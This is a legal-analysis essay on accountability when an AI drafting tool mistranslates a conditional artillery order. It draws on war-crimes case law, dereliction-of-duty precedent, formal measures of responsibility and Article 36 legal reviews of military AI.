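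The judgment also settled who counts as a superior. Zdravko Mucić had no valid formal appointment, but he ran the camp, and the judges treated him as its commander because he had the power to prevent or punish crimes there. His co-defendant Zejnil Delalić had held various official positions and had issued orders about the prison. Prosecutors argued that substantial influence over the guards should be enough to make him their superior. The judges disagreed, and ICTY's *Appeal Judgement in the Celebici case* (2001) records that they upheld his acquittal.

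Effective control is harder to judge in the version of the bridge order where the guns belong to an ally. Coalition commanders often direct another country's troops without being able to discipline them, because each country usually keeps that power over its own troops. A commander who can stop the ally's battery from firing, or whose report would lead the ally to investigate, may well have effective control. One who can only make requests has influence but not effective control. A headquarters that sends an order in a foreign language to an allied gun line could be in either position, whatever the organisation chart shows.

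### How much risk an order may carry

General Tihomir Blaškić commanded the Bosnian Croat army in central Bosnia when its units attacked Muslim villages in 1993. The trial judges convicted him on nineteen counts and sentenced him to 45 years in prison. Where they did not find that he had wanted the crimes, they considered it enough that he had ordered an attack knowing and accepting the risk of crimes. They noted that he had sent in military police despite knowing that some of them were criminals.

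On appeal, in the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Tihomir Blaskic* (2004), the judges said that this standard was too low because violations are always possible in war, so any commander who issued an order would be guilty. They compared national laws on recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk. The American Model Penal Code requires the risk to be "substantial and unjustifiable". Australia's High Court had ruled that a person who kills without meaning to is a murderer if they knew that death or serious injury was probable, but not if they knew only that it was possible. The appeal judges decided that guilt requires "awareness of the substantial likelihood that a crime will be committed" in carrying out the order.

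The appeal judges also rejected the trial judges' view that a commander's ignorance was no defence if it came from negligence. They returned to the Čelebići test and warned that talk of negligence in command responsibility would lead to "confusion of thought". But they accepted that prosecutors need not always prove that the commander's inaction caused the crimes.

According to The Irish Times' *War crime sentence reduced*, the appeal judges threw out sixteen of the nineteen charges but upheld convictions for lesser crimes, including the use of Muslims as human shields. ICTY's *Case Information Sheet* lists a new sentence of nine years and his release on 2 August 2004, four days after the judgment. The change in the law doesn't fully explain the outcome, because the judges had also admitted 108 items of new evidence, and Croatia had opened its archives only after the trial evidence was largely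 complete.

Nobody who signed the bridge order was aware of a substantial likelihood that the guns would hit the convoy. The commander knew, as every commander does, that timetables slip and staffs make mistakes, but the appeal judges refused to treat this ordinary risk as criminal.

### Measures that fall short

If a court nevertheless found a crime, it might ask whether the commander had taken all necessary and reasonable measures. The most recent major authority on that question is the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose militia committed murder, rape and pillage in the Central African Republic. ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* recounts that ICC trial judges convicted him as a commander in 2016 and sentenced him to eighteen years. The appeal judges acquitted him two years later by three votes to two.

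Bemba had set up inquiries and trials, which the trial judges found inadequate. The ICC's *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo* (2018) overturned that finding. The majority reasoned that measures cannot be faulted "merely because of shortfalls in their execution", according to an extract in *Commanders' duty and the administration of justice* (2018). A commander who sets up an independent inquiry must leave it free to do its work. According to the ICC's summary, the majority also found that the duty to act depends on the commander's material ability, meaning what that person could actually do at the time. The trial judges had listed things that Bemba could have done. Amnesty International's *Making sense of command responsibility* faults them for relying on very general measures without clearly proving each omission, and credits the majority for rejecting that approach.

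The five partial reviews seem analogous, since the commander appointed competent officers to check the order, each did the assigned work, and the gap between their checks was a shortfall in execution. On the majority's approach, a prosecutor would have to show that a comparison check was necessary, reasonable and possible that night, not just that the commander might have ordered one. This would be easy for the English order, where the check meant reading one paragraph against a transcript, and much harder for the translation if the headquarters had no linguist.

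I would not put too much weight on the analogy with Bemba, though. His measures were aimed at crimes he had heard about, while the brigade's reviews were meant to catch mistakes. The Bemba decision also had a majority of only one, which makes it a weak basis for the argument.

### A commander who knew the tool's habits

The case changes if the officers who trained the staff on the tool had warned the commander a week earlier that it tends to translate conditions as times, and the commander still signed the bridge order without checking any of its conditions.

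Command responsibility still doesn't fit. Like news that soldiers have been drinking, the warning gives the commander a general reason to expect trouble, but the trouble to expect is a drafting error. The gunners aren't about to commit a crime, and the warning gives the commander no reason to think they are.

Liability for ordering is more plausible, because the warned commander has issued an order knowing that something may be wrong with it. It then depends on how likely a crime was and how likely the commander thought it was. To use invented figures, if the tool alters half of the conditions it handles and one convoy in five runs late, the chance that this order allows fire on an occupied bridge is one in ten. The chance of a crime is lower still once the commander allows for someone noticing and stopping the guns. The appeal judges in the Blaškić case did not put a number on "substantial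 likelihood", but one in ten looks too low to meet that standard. The ICC's requirement of knowing that a result will occur is, on its wording, stricter still.

Recklessness under national law is a more serious threat to this commander. Under the Model Penal Code, it depends on whether the risk was justified as well as how large it was, and a one-in-ten risk of shelling ambulances is hard to justify when a few minutes' reading would remove it. A national court could reasonably convict the warned commander of a reckless killing while an international court acquitted them of a war crime.

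Suppose the commander learns at 0250 that the convoy is still on the bridge, could stop the guns, and lets them fire. There is no longer a mistake of fact, because the commander knows what will happen in the ordinary course of events. The gunners may still be innocent, but Article 25 also covers a person who commits a crime through someone else, whether or not that other person is guilty. The mistranslation explains how the order came to allow the shelling, but it is no defence, because the commander has knowingly adopted the result.

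### The duty to take precautions

The law of war also sets stricter duties for commanders preparing attacks than the criminal courts do. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also refrain from attacks likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target has special protection or that the harm would be excessive. The duty to verify is also customary law (Sari, 2026, *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*), so it binds States that never joined the Protocol.

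The commander's original sentence was itself a precaution of this kind, because it made the attack depend on someone confirming that night that the last vehicle was off the bridge. The AI removed the precaution when it replaced this condition with a time, but the order looked just as careful.

Sari divides the duty to verify a target into four parts: gathering information, assessing how reliable it is, deciding whether the target is lawful, and identifying the specific person or object to be attacked. In the bridge order, the legal adviser decided that the bridge was lawful and the intelligence officer confirmed that it was the right bridge. Nobody assessed the reliability of the text that specified when to fire. It is debatable whether this part of the duty extends to a drafting tool, since Sari is writing about information on targets. But a fire order whose timing depends on when a convoy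 leaves a bridge seems to call for some assurance that the timing is right.

Sari's article is mainly about weapons that find and attack targets by themselves. It distinguishes these from decision-support systems, which inform people but do not apply force. The brigade's drafting tool is a decision-support system, so the duty stays with the people who use it. Sari argues that if a weapon picks the individual target, commanders cannot complete the verification when they switch it on, because nobody yet knows what it will attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that they must complete it before launch. The same disagreement could arise if AI converted the bridge order directly into instructions for drones. A drone told to attack any supply truck on the bridge from 0300 would need some way to tell trucks from ambulances without a gunner's help.

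Breaking Article 57 is not automatically a crime. Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Duty of commanders* stresses that a commander's conduct can violate the law of war without being a war crime for the ICC. If the convoy included civilians, a court could find that the brigade had not done everything feasible to protect them. The State might then owe their families reparation, even if no one had committed a crime. What was feasible would again depend on whether anyone at the headquarters could read both texts.

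### Whether software could count as a subordinate

Some lawyers and researchers want to extend command responsibility to machines, so that a breach of these duties could bring criminal guilt. They argue that the judges in Čelebići based a superior's guilt on the power to control subordinates, and that a commander has more control over software than over soldiers. The commander can restrict it, test it or turn it off, and it will never disobey out of anger or fear. If commanders answer for their soldiers' crimes but not for what their machines do, they can reduce their legal risk by replacing soldiers with machines. The wording of Article 28 supports this argument, because a commander who has read about a system's weaknesses arguably "should have known" what it would do.

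Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, consider this argument as applied to cyber weapons that act without human approval, and conclude that it faces serious obstacles. The system cannot form a criminal intent, and it may act so fast that no warning reaches the commander before the harm occurs. They cite the Blaškić appeal as the leading authority against treating knowledge of what a system could do as knowledge of what it did. They accept that Article 28 is broader, but think the two kinds of knowledge are still far apart.

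They somewhat overstate the obstacle. The sentence they quote from the Blaškić judgment, that knowing of "any kind of risk, however low" is not enough, concerns liability for ordering. For command responsibility, the appeal judges kept the Čelebići test, under which general warnings can be enough. The Čelebići judges saw no material difference between that test and "should have known", provided that the commander already had some general information to follow up. A commander with written notice of a tool's known defects might meet either test. Speed also matters less for orders, because a draft order can sit in a headquarters for hours before the guns fire.

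Other objections are harder to answer. Article 22 of the Rome Statute requires judges to interpret crimes strictly and forbids them to extend a definition by analogy, so the ICC could not decide that "forces" includes software. The Čelebići judges required a subordinate whom the superior could prevent from offending or punish afterwards. A commander can withdraw a faulty program, but that is closer to repairing a rifle than to disciplining a soldier. States could avoid these difficulties by amending the treaty, but they would then have to define a crime that a machine can commit without a mind. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has instead proposed "war torts", which would make the State pay for the harm without addressing individual guilt. Malik and colleagues propose a measure outside the courts, requiring governments to notify a parliamentary committee within 72 hours of authorising such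 a system.

Extending the doctrine to treat the AI as a subordinate would achieve nothing in the case of the bridge order, even if States agreed to it. If a human captain had honestly misheard the commander and written "from 0300", the captain would have made a bad mistake and might face discipline, but would have committed no war crime, so the commander would have no crime to answer for. The argument for the extension is much stronger for machines that choose whom to kill, because a soldier who did the same thing might well be a murderer.

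A State that wanted to punish what happened at the bridge would need an offence for the carelessness itself, such as issuing an order to fire without checking the AI translation against the original. It would also have to decide who commits that offence when the commander asked five officers to check the order and none of them looked at the transcript.

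## Each reviewer answers for the part checked

One answer is to hold each officer responsible for the check that the commander assigned. The intelligence officer would answer for the map reference, the fires officer for the guns and the legal adviser for the lawfulness of the target, while the commander would still answer for the whole order. Armies already work partly like this. U.S. Army regulation, for example, lets commanders hold staff officers responsible for delegated work. Engineering has a similar precedent in the Hyatt Regency collapse, after which the engineer in day-to-day charge lost his licence along with the one who sealed the drawings.

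There is a good case for dividing accountability by task. A commander cannot personally confirm that the guns are in range, supplied and free at 0300, but the fires officer can. If the guns could not reach the bridge, questioning only the commander would be unfair, and an inquiry would learn little from it. Officers who know beforehand what they will answer for also have a reason to check it well.

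The bridge order is a difficult case for this view because all five officers did their part correctly. Applied strictly, the view holds none of them accountable for the shelling of the convoy. Its supporters can accept that result and look for fault elsewhere, or they can argue that an officer's part includes more than the item on the checklist. Judges have leaned both ways.

### Staff officers at Nuremberg

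In the High Command trial at Nuremberg in 1948, American judges had to decide how far staff officers were responsible for orders issued in a commander's name. Among the defendants, generals testified that they left some work to their chiefs of staff and did not always know what went out under their authority, while staff officers insisted that the commander alone was responsible.

The United Nations War Crimes Commission reports that the judges doubted both accounts. A commander's idea has no effect until the staff turns it into a proper order. If the idea is criminal, a staff officer who "puts that idea into the form of a military order", or personally sees that it reaches the units, also commits a crime. Some defendants said they had sometimes softened a superior's wishes for the sake of legality and humanity. The judges counted this against them, reasoning that men with the power to improve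 an order could also use it for other ends and were not "mere transcribers of orders".

They were more lenient towards chiefs of staff who had taken no part in a criminal order. A chief of staff signs on the commander's behalf but has no command authority over the units below, so all he can do about their crimes is report them to the commander.

Eight months earlier, in the Hostages trial, the tribunal that sentenced Field Marshal List had acquitted two chiefs of staff on similar grounds. One of them, Hermann Foertsch, knew that German forces in the Balkans were unlawfully killing civilians, and he had distributed some of the orders, including one that suggested shooting 100 Serbs for each German killed. According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Law Reports Vol 8*, the tribunal found that his knowledge alone was not enough to convict him, since he had no command authority in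 the field, had tried to get some unlawful orders withdrawn, and had committed no act that showed criminal intent.

Kurt von Geitner served the commanding general in Serbia and initialled or signed orders to shoot hostages. A special legal officer worked on each application for a reprisal, the commander decided, and von Geitner prepared the text and approved its form. According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission, he claimed that he did nothing more. In a speech in the Harvard Law School Library's *Transcript for NMT 7* (1948), a defence lawyer in the same trial compared a staff officer to a court clerk, who has no duty to check whether the judge's sentence is right. The tribunal acquitted von Geitner because prosecutors had not shown that he took a consenting part in the crimes, and because he had no authority to prevent them.

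Von Geitner resembles the bridge order's reviewers more closely than anyone else in these trials, since he checked one aspect of an order and escaped liability for the rest. But his case shows a danger in dividing accountability by task, because a narrow job description helped to protect him even though he could read what the orders said. The High Command judges, who seem to have seen this danger, accepted the acquittals as sound on their facts but refused to conclude from them that a commander's guilt absolves the chief of staff. The Commission also notes that other courts had convicted chiefs of staff who played a more willing and active part.

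The bridge order put no criminal idea into writing, so military discipline is a more realistic threat to its reviewers.

### Dereliction of duty

Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal code of the American armed forces, punishes anyone who is "derelict in the performance of his duties". A prosecutor must prove that the accused had certain duties, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Updated Arts. 92 & 93 (Part IV)* (2015). The prosecutor must also prove that the accused "knew or reasonably should have known" of them (*MCM Article 92*) and failed in them wilfully, through neglect or through culpable inefficiency. If the charge alleges that the failure killed or badly injured someone, the prosecutor must prove that too, according to UCMJ Defense's *Article 92 UCMJ Dereliction of Duty*.

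Ordinary negligence is enough for dereliction, meaning a lack of the care that a reasonably prudent person would have taken in the same circumstances. In *United States v. Blanks*, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces confirmed that military law has recognised negligent dereliction since the code began. In *United States v. Kelchner*, however, the court observed that poor performance may result from ineptitude, which is not dereliction. An officer who carefully compared the two versions of the bridge order and still missed the difference might have that defence.

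Lance Corporal Rother's death in the Californian desert shows how the offence works when several people share a task. On 30 August 1988 a Marine battalion was about to make a night drive. According to the U.S. Navy-Marine Corps Court of Military Review's *United States v. Lawson*, First Lieutenant Lawson had orders to post guides in pairs at four road junctions, list their names, and give the list to Captain Edwards, who was arranging to pick them up. Lawson left late, two men short and without a list. At the first junction he split a pair, leaving Rother alone by a rock about 400 yards from the correct spot and 200 yards off the main road.

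Edwards told a lieutenant to collect the guides but could not say how many there were or who they were. The lieutenant briefed a staff sergeant, who briefed a driver, and none of them had a list. Rother's partner told the driver who picked him up that Rother was still "out there". The driver replied that the partner could fetch Rother but would be left behind. Marines from another battalion, who were already on the vehicle, thought their unit might collect him. The next morning Lawson asked a senior officer whether everyone was back and was told that all was well as far as the officer knew.

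A fellow guide then noticed that nobody had claimed the card for Rother's rifle, but his platoon told him that Rother was away on guard duty. Proudfoot (2023), a Marine officer, writes in the *Marine Corps Gazette* that on the night of 1 September, when the rifle was still unaccounted for, the unit realised Rother was missing. Rother died of exposure.

A court-martial convicted Lawson of dereliction for splitting the pair, of disobeying the order to hand over the list, and of unrelated drink-driving offences. It sentenced him to dismissal and confinement. He argued that officers who make tactical decisions should be punished only for gross negligence. The U.S. Court of Military Appeals rejected that argument in *United States v. Lawson* (1993) and held that simple negligence was the right test. The lower court had already ruled that other people's failures did not excuse him, calling his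 own failure a key link in the chain that led to Rother's death.

Several Marines each handled part of the recovery, and without a list of the men who had gone out, nobody could check that all of them had come back. The list would have served the same purpose as the commander's original sentence in a check of the translation. But Lawson had orders to make the list, while none of the five reviewers had orders to read the transcript. His case would be a strong precedent against any of them who had skipped an assigned check, but it is weaker against officers who did everything they were told.

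It still has some use, because the lower court added that good judgment would have required a detailed list whatever the order said. On that reasoning, a duty can include an obvious step that nobody wrote down. But the list was a natural part of posting the guides, and Lawson posted them. A prosecutor would have to show that comparing the order with the transcript was just as natural a part of a particular officer's check. That would be hard to do in the case of the intelligence officer, whose concern was the map reference.

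### The legal adviser's part

Of the five reviewers, only the legal adviser has a role set out in a treaty. Article 82 of Additional Protocol I requires legal advisers to be available "when necessary, to advise military commanders at the appropriate level" (Dinstein 2021, *Legal Advisers in the Field during Armed Conflict*). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considers this a duty of every State under both treaty and customary law. According to the ICRC's *Legal Advisers in Armed Forces*, States taught their forces the law mainly through manuals until the Second World War, and many later began to employ lawyers as the law grew more complicated.

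The duty in Article 82 falls on the State, which complies by having a competent lawyer available, so a lawyer who gives bad advice does not personally break it. The commander still makes the decision. Legal advisers answer for their advice through military discipline and, in many countries, to the legal profession.

How much the adviser had to check depends on how narrowly one reads the job. The adviser correctly confirmed that the bridge was a lawful target. But the UK Ministry of Defence's *JDP 3-46* (2018) describes legal advisers as helping commanders and staff to follow the law of armed conflict throughout planning and execution. That law also requires precautions, and the commander's condition about the convoy was one. The draft gave the time when the convoy was due to be across, so even without the transcript or a second language, a lawyer who read beyond the target could have asked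 what would happen if the convoy was late.

If civilian patients were travelling with the convoy, the lawyer would have had a clear legal reason to ask questions. If it carried only the brigade's own soldiers, the rules on protecting civilians would not strictly apply, and the lawyer could say that the operations officer was responsible for keeping them safe.

### When every miss is decisive

A reviewer might also argue that their own carelessness made no difference, or at most a fifth of the difference. This is one version of the problem of many hands, the difficulty of finding who is responsible when many people each contributed a little. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) offers a way to test the argument.

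The usual test of causation is whether the result would have happened without the person's act. This test gives a strange answer when a candidate wins an election 11–0. Nobody seems to have caused the win, because no single voter could have changed the result. Chockler and Halpern instead count the fewest other changes needed to make one person's act decisive. If that number is k, the person's degree of responsibility is 1/(k+1). An act that was not a cause scores 0.

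In the 11–0 vote, five voters would have to switch sides, making the count 6–5, before any one of the remaining six could change the result alone. So k is 5 and each voter scores 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, any of the six winners could have reversed the result alone, so k is 0 and each of them scores 1. In a 1001–0 vote, k is 500 and each voter scores 1/501.

Suppose any of the five reviewers could have stopped the bridge order by objecting to the changed sentence, but none did. No other change was needed for one reviewer's objection to stop the order, so k is 0 and each reviewer scores 1. The commander, who could have refused to sign, also scores 1. Adding more reviewers with the same power would not lower anyone's score. If instead an order went back only when a majority of the five objected, two others would have to object before one officer's objection could decide the matter, so each reviewer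 would score 1/3.

Credit for catching an error, unlike blame for missing it, is divided among the reviewers. If all five had objected, any one objection would have been decisive only if the other four reviewers had kept silent, so each would score 1/5 for saving the convoy. Chockler and Halpern use the same arithmetic to measure how well a system tolerates faults. If any one of three components can do a job, each scores 1/3, and the system can survive the failure of any two.

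These scores are not shares of a total, so a court could not use them to divide compensation. Six people scored 1 for the same shelling, and *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), a later account of the measure, notes that degrees of responsibility do not behave like probabilities. The scores do refute the excuse that four other people also missed the error.

The result depends heavily on what one imagines the officer doing differently, and Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that the choice of variables in such a model may not be obvious. If the question is whether the intelligence officer objected for any reason, the officer scores 1, because wrongly rejecting a correct map reference would also have saved the convoy. But nobody should be blamed for failing to make a lucky mistake. If the question is whether the officer checked the map reference properly, the score is 0, because the order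 would have gone out either way. A score of 1 points to a real omission only if the question is whether the officer compared the draft with the transcript.

Even then, it must have been possible for the reviewers to compare the texts. Chockler and Halpern let the person building the model rule out unreasonable alternatives. In the second version of the example, the reviewers had never heard the commander speak. If they also had no way to obtain or read the original order, the model should exclude the possibility that they compared the texts, and their score falls to 0. The mathematics cannot settle whether the comparison was part of a reviewer's job, so the tribunal has to decide that first.

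### What each reviewer knew

A degree of responsibility does not reflect what each person knew. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) repeats an example in which ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. One rifle has live ammunition and the rest have blanks, but nobody knows which rifle is live. The marksman with the live round has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, yet it seems wrong to blame any of them more than the others.

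Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate degree of blame. It is the average of the person's degree of responsibility in each situation they considered possible before acting, weighted by the probability of each situation. Each marksman has a one-in-ten chance of having a degree of responsibility of 1 and a nine-in-ten chance of having 0, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

The same method works for a reviewer at a headquarters that has heard that the tool tends to turn conditions into times. On the earlier invented figures, the order has a one-in-ten chance of allowing fire on an occupied bridge, so an officer who believes that nobody else will compare the texts has a degree of blame of 1/10. If the officer instead thinks that each of the other four has an independent one-in-two chance of having compared them, the chance that none of them has is 1/16. The officer's degree of blame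 then drops to 1/160, although the officer has done the same thing in both cases. If all five think this way, nobody reads the transcript and each has very little blame.

An officer who trusts the tool completely gets no blame at all. Chockler and Halpern address this with the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and whose patient dies. The degree of blame is 0 if it is judged by what the doctor knew. But a lawyer might reply that the medical literature documented the danger, so the doctor should have known about it and taken the patient's blood pressure. By that standard, the degree of blame is high. Chockler and Halpern leave the choice between the two standards to the courts.

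By the stricter standard, complete trust is hard to excuse. The captains at Fort Polk found serious mistakes in their AI's drafts, and an officer who reviews such drafts should expect some. Assuming that a colleague was comparing the texts also doesn't excuse an officer who could easily have found out that nobody was, so the degree of blame in the example returns to 1/10.

Chockler and Halpern do not offer this as a complete measure of moral blame, because it leaves out the person's intentions and what else they could have done. None of the reviewers meant harm, but in the first version of the example, a few minutes checking the transcript would have prevented it.

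### Whether reviewers feel responsible

How responsible people feel for their part is a separate question from how much they should answer for, but it probably affects how carefully they check. The delivery-drone experiment by Faas and colleagues offers some evidence. Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash, and felt that they had known less and contributed less to the outcome. Participants who had a choice spread responsibility among themselves, the AI and its developer. Faas and colleagues worry that people who treat software as a moral agent may assume that its recommendations already reflect moral concerns.

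The AI's help improved performance only when it left participants one available action. Over the first nine flights, those participants chose faster and more accurately than the rest, while those with two actions did no better than those with six. Designers of a review process could face the same trade-off. A reviewer who receives a finished order and a single question about a map reference will probably answer quickly and correctly, but may not feel answerable for the rest of the order.

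This is only suggestive. Each participant worked alone, so the experiment did not test whether sharing a review with four colleagues weakens the feeling further. The AI also hid actions from the participants, whereas nobody prevented the five officers from reading the rest of the order.

### Whether anyone had to notice the gap

If accountability is divided by task, the hardest question is who answers for a task that nobody was assigned. If the whole staff had a duty to make sure the order was right, each officer may have owed that duty in full, just as every passer-by who sees smoke should raise the alarm unless they know that someone else has. Or the staff may have owed it only as a body, with no particular officer bound to act. A court-martial tries individuals and must find that the accused personally had a duty, so it cannot convict anyone for failing in a duty that belongs only to the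 staff as a body.

There is a case for holding each officer to the full duty. The five were trained professionals, a wrong fire order can kill people, and one question to the chief of staff would have revealed the gap. The Marines who left Rother behind also had reason to think somebody else would collect him, but few people would call that a good excuse.

The objection is that an order has countless possible gaps. Nobody in the example checked the weather either, or whether the bridge could bear the ambulances' weight. An officer who spends part of the ninety minutes looking for missing checks has less time for the assigned one. An officer also needs to know who has all the other tasks to notice that one is missing, and most reviewers see only their own.

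The chief of staff, who assigns the work, does see them all. The High Command judges described the post as making sure the commander's wishes are carried out, and checking that every paragraph is filled in is a small part of that job. Of the five, the chief of staff therefore has the most to answer for, although a court-martial might hesitate to convict if no procedure mentioned comparison checks.

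The operations officer comes next, because an officer responsible for timing should have asked what the firing time depended on. Checking 0300 against the timetable could only show that the AI had copied the number correctly. The legal adviser and the fires officer had weaker reasons to ask about the convoy, and the intelligence officer had almost none. Any of them who heard the commander state the condition would have more to explain, because they might have noticed that it was missing.

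Even the intelligence officer owed the commander an accurate account of what the check covered. The statement "The map reference is correct" is true, but "Reviewed" beside a signature suggests a much broader check, as the stamps on the Hyatt Regency drawings did. An officer who lets a commander believe that the whole order has been read carefully should answer for that false impression.

The reviewers deserve little blame if they had no reason to suspect the tool. A warning that it translated conditions as times would have changed what each of them should have known, and only people who had tested the tool could have given that warning.

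## Those who built, approved and fielded the tool

A tool that mistranslates conditions as times will make the same error in every headquarters that uses it. A company wrote the software, a defence ministry bought it, and an official judged it ready for a brigade. On this view, the decisive failure came months before the commander gave the order, and the brigade was only the first unit to lose people because of it.

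This view depends on who had the best chance of finding the fault. Officers at a headquarters may have only ninety minutes for a whole order. A tester without that deadline could give the tool two hundred spoken instructions containing "until", "unless" or "only if" and count how many came out as clock times. A tester who finds the pattern can warn every unit that receives the tool, while an officer who spots the change in one order protects one convoy.

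If the testers knew that the tool drops conditions from orders and kept quiet, they have more to answer for than anyone who read the order that night. This is true even though armies knowingly issue imperfect equipment and officers already know that AI makes mistakes, as the captains at Fort Polk did. Knowing only that the tool makes mistakes gives a hurried officer very little idea of where to look for them.

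### How a State reviews a new weapon

Before a new weapon, means or method of warfare reaches the troops, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires the State that studies, develops, acquires or adopts it to determine whether its use would break international law "in some or all circumstances". *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) explains how such a review works.

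Each State chooses its reviewers. Some States have a standing committee, while others can appoint one for the occasion or leave the work to a single official. Even a commander in the field can conduct the review with a legal adviser, though Buchan suspects the two would often lack the technical knowledge to judge AI. Reviewers need to know more than the law of war, because Article 36 covers every rule of international law that binds the State, including human rights and environmental law.

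Reviewers must understand the evidence, though they do not have to be engineers. The evidence can include test results, computer models, technical specifications and an account of how the developers trained the system. Reviewers usually need technical experts to explain it, and may need the company's own staff if the State bought the system. A State that buys a system cannot simply accept the seller's assurance that it is lawful, or another State's review of it.

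The reviewers then ask whether any rule specifically bans or restricts the item. If none does, they turn to general rules, such as the ban on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. They judge the item's normal or expected use and need not consider every possible misuse.

A review can end in approval, approval with conditions, or refusal. Buchan imagines a driverless vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that tells soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does much worse at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. Reviewers could approve it and give commanders a checklist to keep it within the conditions where it works. AI may need stricter conditions, such as direct human control, because its developers cannot always explain its results and its training data may not resemble the battlefield. If no condition is adequate, reviewers may refuse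 the system.

According to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), published by a law-of-war centre at West Point, States treat the legal review as advice to a decision-maker, who also receives technical, operational and ethical advice. The decision-maker should reject equipment if the review finds its normal use unlawful. After a favourable review, the decision-maker can still reject the equipment for other reasons, such as poor test results, and so has to answer for accepting it.

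Article 36 does not require anyone to test how efficiently equipment works. The lawyers ask whether the drafting tool would lead the army to break international law. If its errors endangered only the army's own soldiers, the lawyers might find few legal problems, since the rules on attacks mainly protect civilians. A conscientious lawyer could therefore approve the tool used for the bridge order, and the shelling could still happen. Finding that kind of error is mainly a job for technical testers.

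### Whether a translation tool needs a review

The drafting tool does not fire anything, so it is not a weapon. It might still be a means of warfare under the definition Buchan uses, which covers equipment that is not a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability of the force". Whether equipment qualifies depends on how it works and what it does on the battlefield.

Buchan argues that Article 36 covers AI that helps people make decisions if it processes information for targeting, but not if it maps terrain or helps ships and aircraft navigate. He counts three Israeli systems as means of warfare even though human officers make the final decisions: Lavender, which marks people as suspected militants; Gospel, which picks out buildings and other structures; and Where's Daddy?, which tracks people to their homes.

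The drafting tool is close to this line. It wrote the sentence that told the gunners when to fire, but it did not find the bridge or suggest attacking it. The tool differs from a word processor, which keeps the words its user typed. This weakens an argument that an opponent of review could make, that radios and word processors also carry fire orders and few people would call them means of warfare.

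Klonowska, a legal scholar whose work Buchan discusses, implies that decision aids can be means of warfare, but concludes that they need a review in any case because they are at least methods of warfare. A method is the general way in which a force uses its weapons, such as high-altitude bombing, and does not include the tactics soldiers use in a particular engagement. One staff's experiment with AI would probably not qualify, but an army's routine use of software to turn commanders' guidance into fire orders arguably would, because it changes how the army fights.

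The Lieber Institute article warns against being too legalistic about such categories and favours asking which of a tool's functions international law regulates, and whether the tool can comply with that law. If the convoy carried civilian patients, the timing of fire on the bridge would be such a function, because the duty to take precautions governs it.

Goussac and Liivoja (2026), in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, find a legal basis for reviews outside Article 36, in Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, under which States undertake to respect the law of war and ensure respect for it. A State that fields military AI without assessing whether its forces can use it lawfully has not taken a reasonable step to prevent violations. This duty extends beyond weapons, means and methods, and it binds States that never joined Additional Protocol I. Buchan also thinks Common Article 1 requires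 reviews, but only before fielding and only for compliance with the law of war.

American practice is narrower still. The United States has not joined the Protocol, and it holds reviews as a matter of policy, only for weapons and weapon systems. Software can belong to a weapon system if it is integral to the weapon, as the Netherlands and Switzerland accept for a missile's targeting sensor. But a 1979 US Army regulation that Buchan quotes limits the term to components with "a direct injuring or damaging effect", and no drafting tool has such an effect.

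These tests lead to different results for the three uses of AI on orders. Software that writes orders from speech may handle everything from ambulance routes to artillery. Under the line Buchan draws, it would need no review for writing supply annexes, but there is a fair argument for reviewing it once it writes fire instructions. Since the same software does both, it is sensible to review it for the most dangerous paragraph it will write, though American policy would not require that.

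Translation between languages is harder to classify, because an army may buy a translator for training courses and later use it on orders. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, call this kind of change "intention creep". Their example is Project Maven, an American video-analysis tool that operators later repurposed for targeting. They argue that such a change can trigger a fresh review. But the change may come when nobody is buying anything, so no procurement office would notice it. The officer who first puts a fire order through the translator is best placed to notice.

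The case for review is strongest where AI converts speech into instructions for armed drones. Buchan treats Israel's whole Iron Dome air defence as one weapon system because an unbroken chain leads from spotting a missile to shooting it down. If a drone acts on a converted sentence that no person has read, the converter is part of a similar chain. Even an American reviewer would find it hard to approve the drones without examining the converter. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that autonomous weapons and decision aids can be hard to tell apart in practice.

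### When the software changes

Article 36 applies only to what is "new". Buchan argues that a material change makes existing equipment new. Defensive software needs another review if programmers modify it to pursue attackers into the attackers' own networks, but a drone that engineers make lighter to save fuel does not. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) suggests borrowing a similar rule from the Tallinn Manual, an expert guide to the law of cyber operations. Under it, "significant changes" trigger a review, while "minor changes" that leave the operational effects alone do not. According to the ICRC, Belgium reviews weapons already in its arsenal if a modification alters their function.

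These tests suit changes that somebody designed. An updated language model still turns speech into orders, but it may treat the word "until" differently. Perhaps nobody intended that, and the company's list of changes may not mention it. The Belgian test would not require a new review because the model's function is the same, even though a change that affects when guns fire is material by any ordinary standard.

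Updates also arrive quickly. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for suppliers to be able to deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release, and Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) quotes the strategy's instruction to make this "a primary procurement criterion". Goussac and Liivoja observe that armed forces increasingly buy AI as a service, which changes while they use it. A full legal review of every version would be a heavy burden. Australia's guide extends reviews of autonomous weapons throughout their working life, but Buchan does not think Article 36 requires continuous review.

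A quicker option is to repeat the same test on each new version. If the testers kept their two hundred instructions, they could do this well within 30 days. They would send the tool back to the lawyers only if it did worse or if an earlier condition of approval no longer suited the new version.

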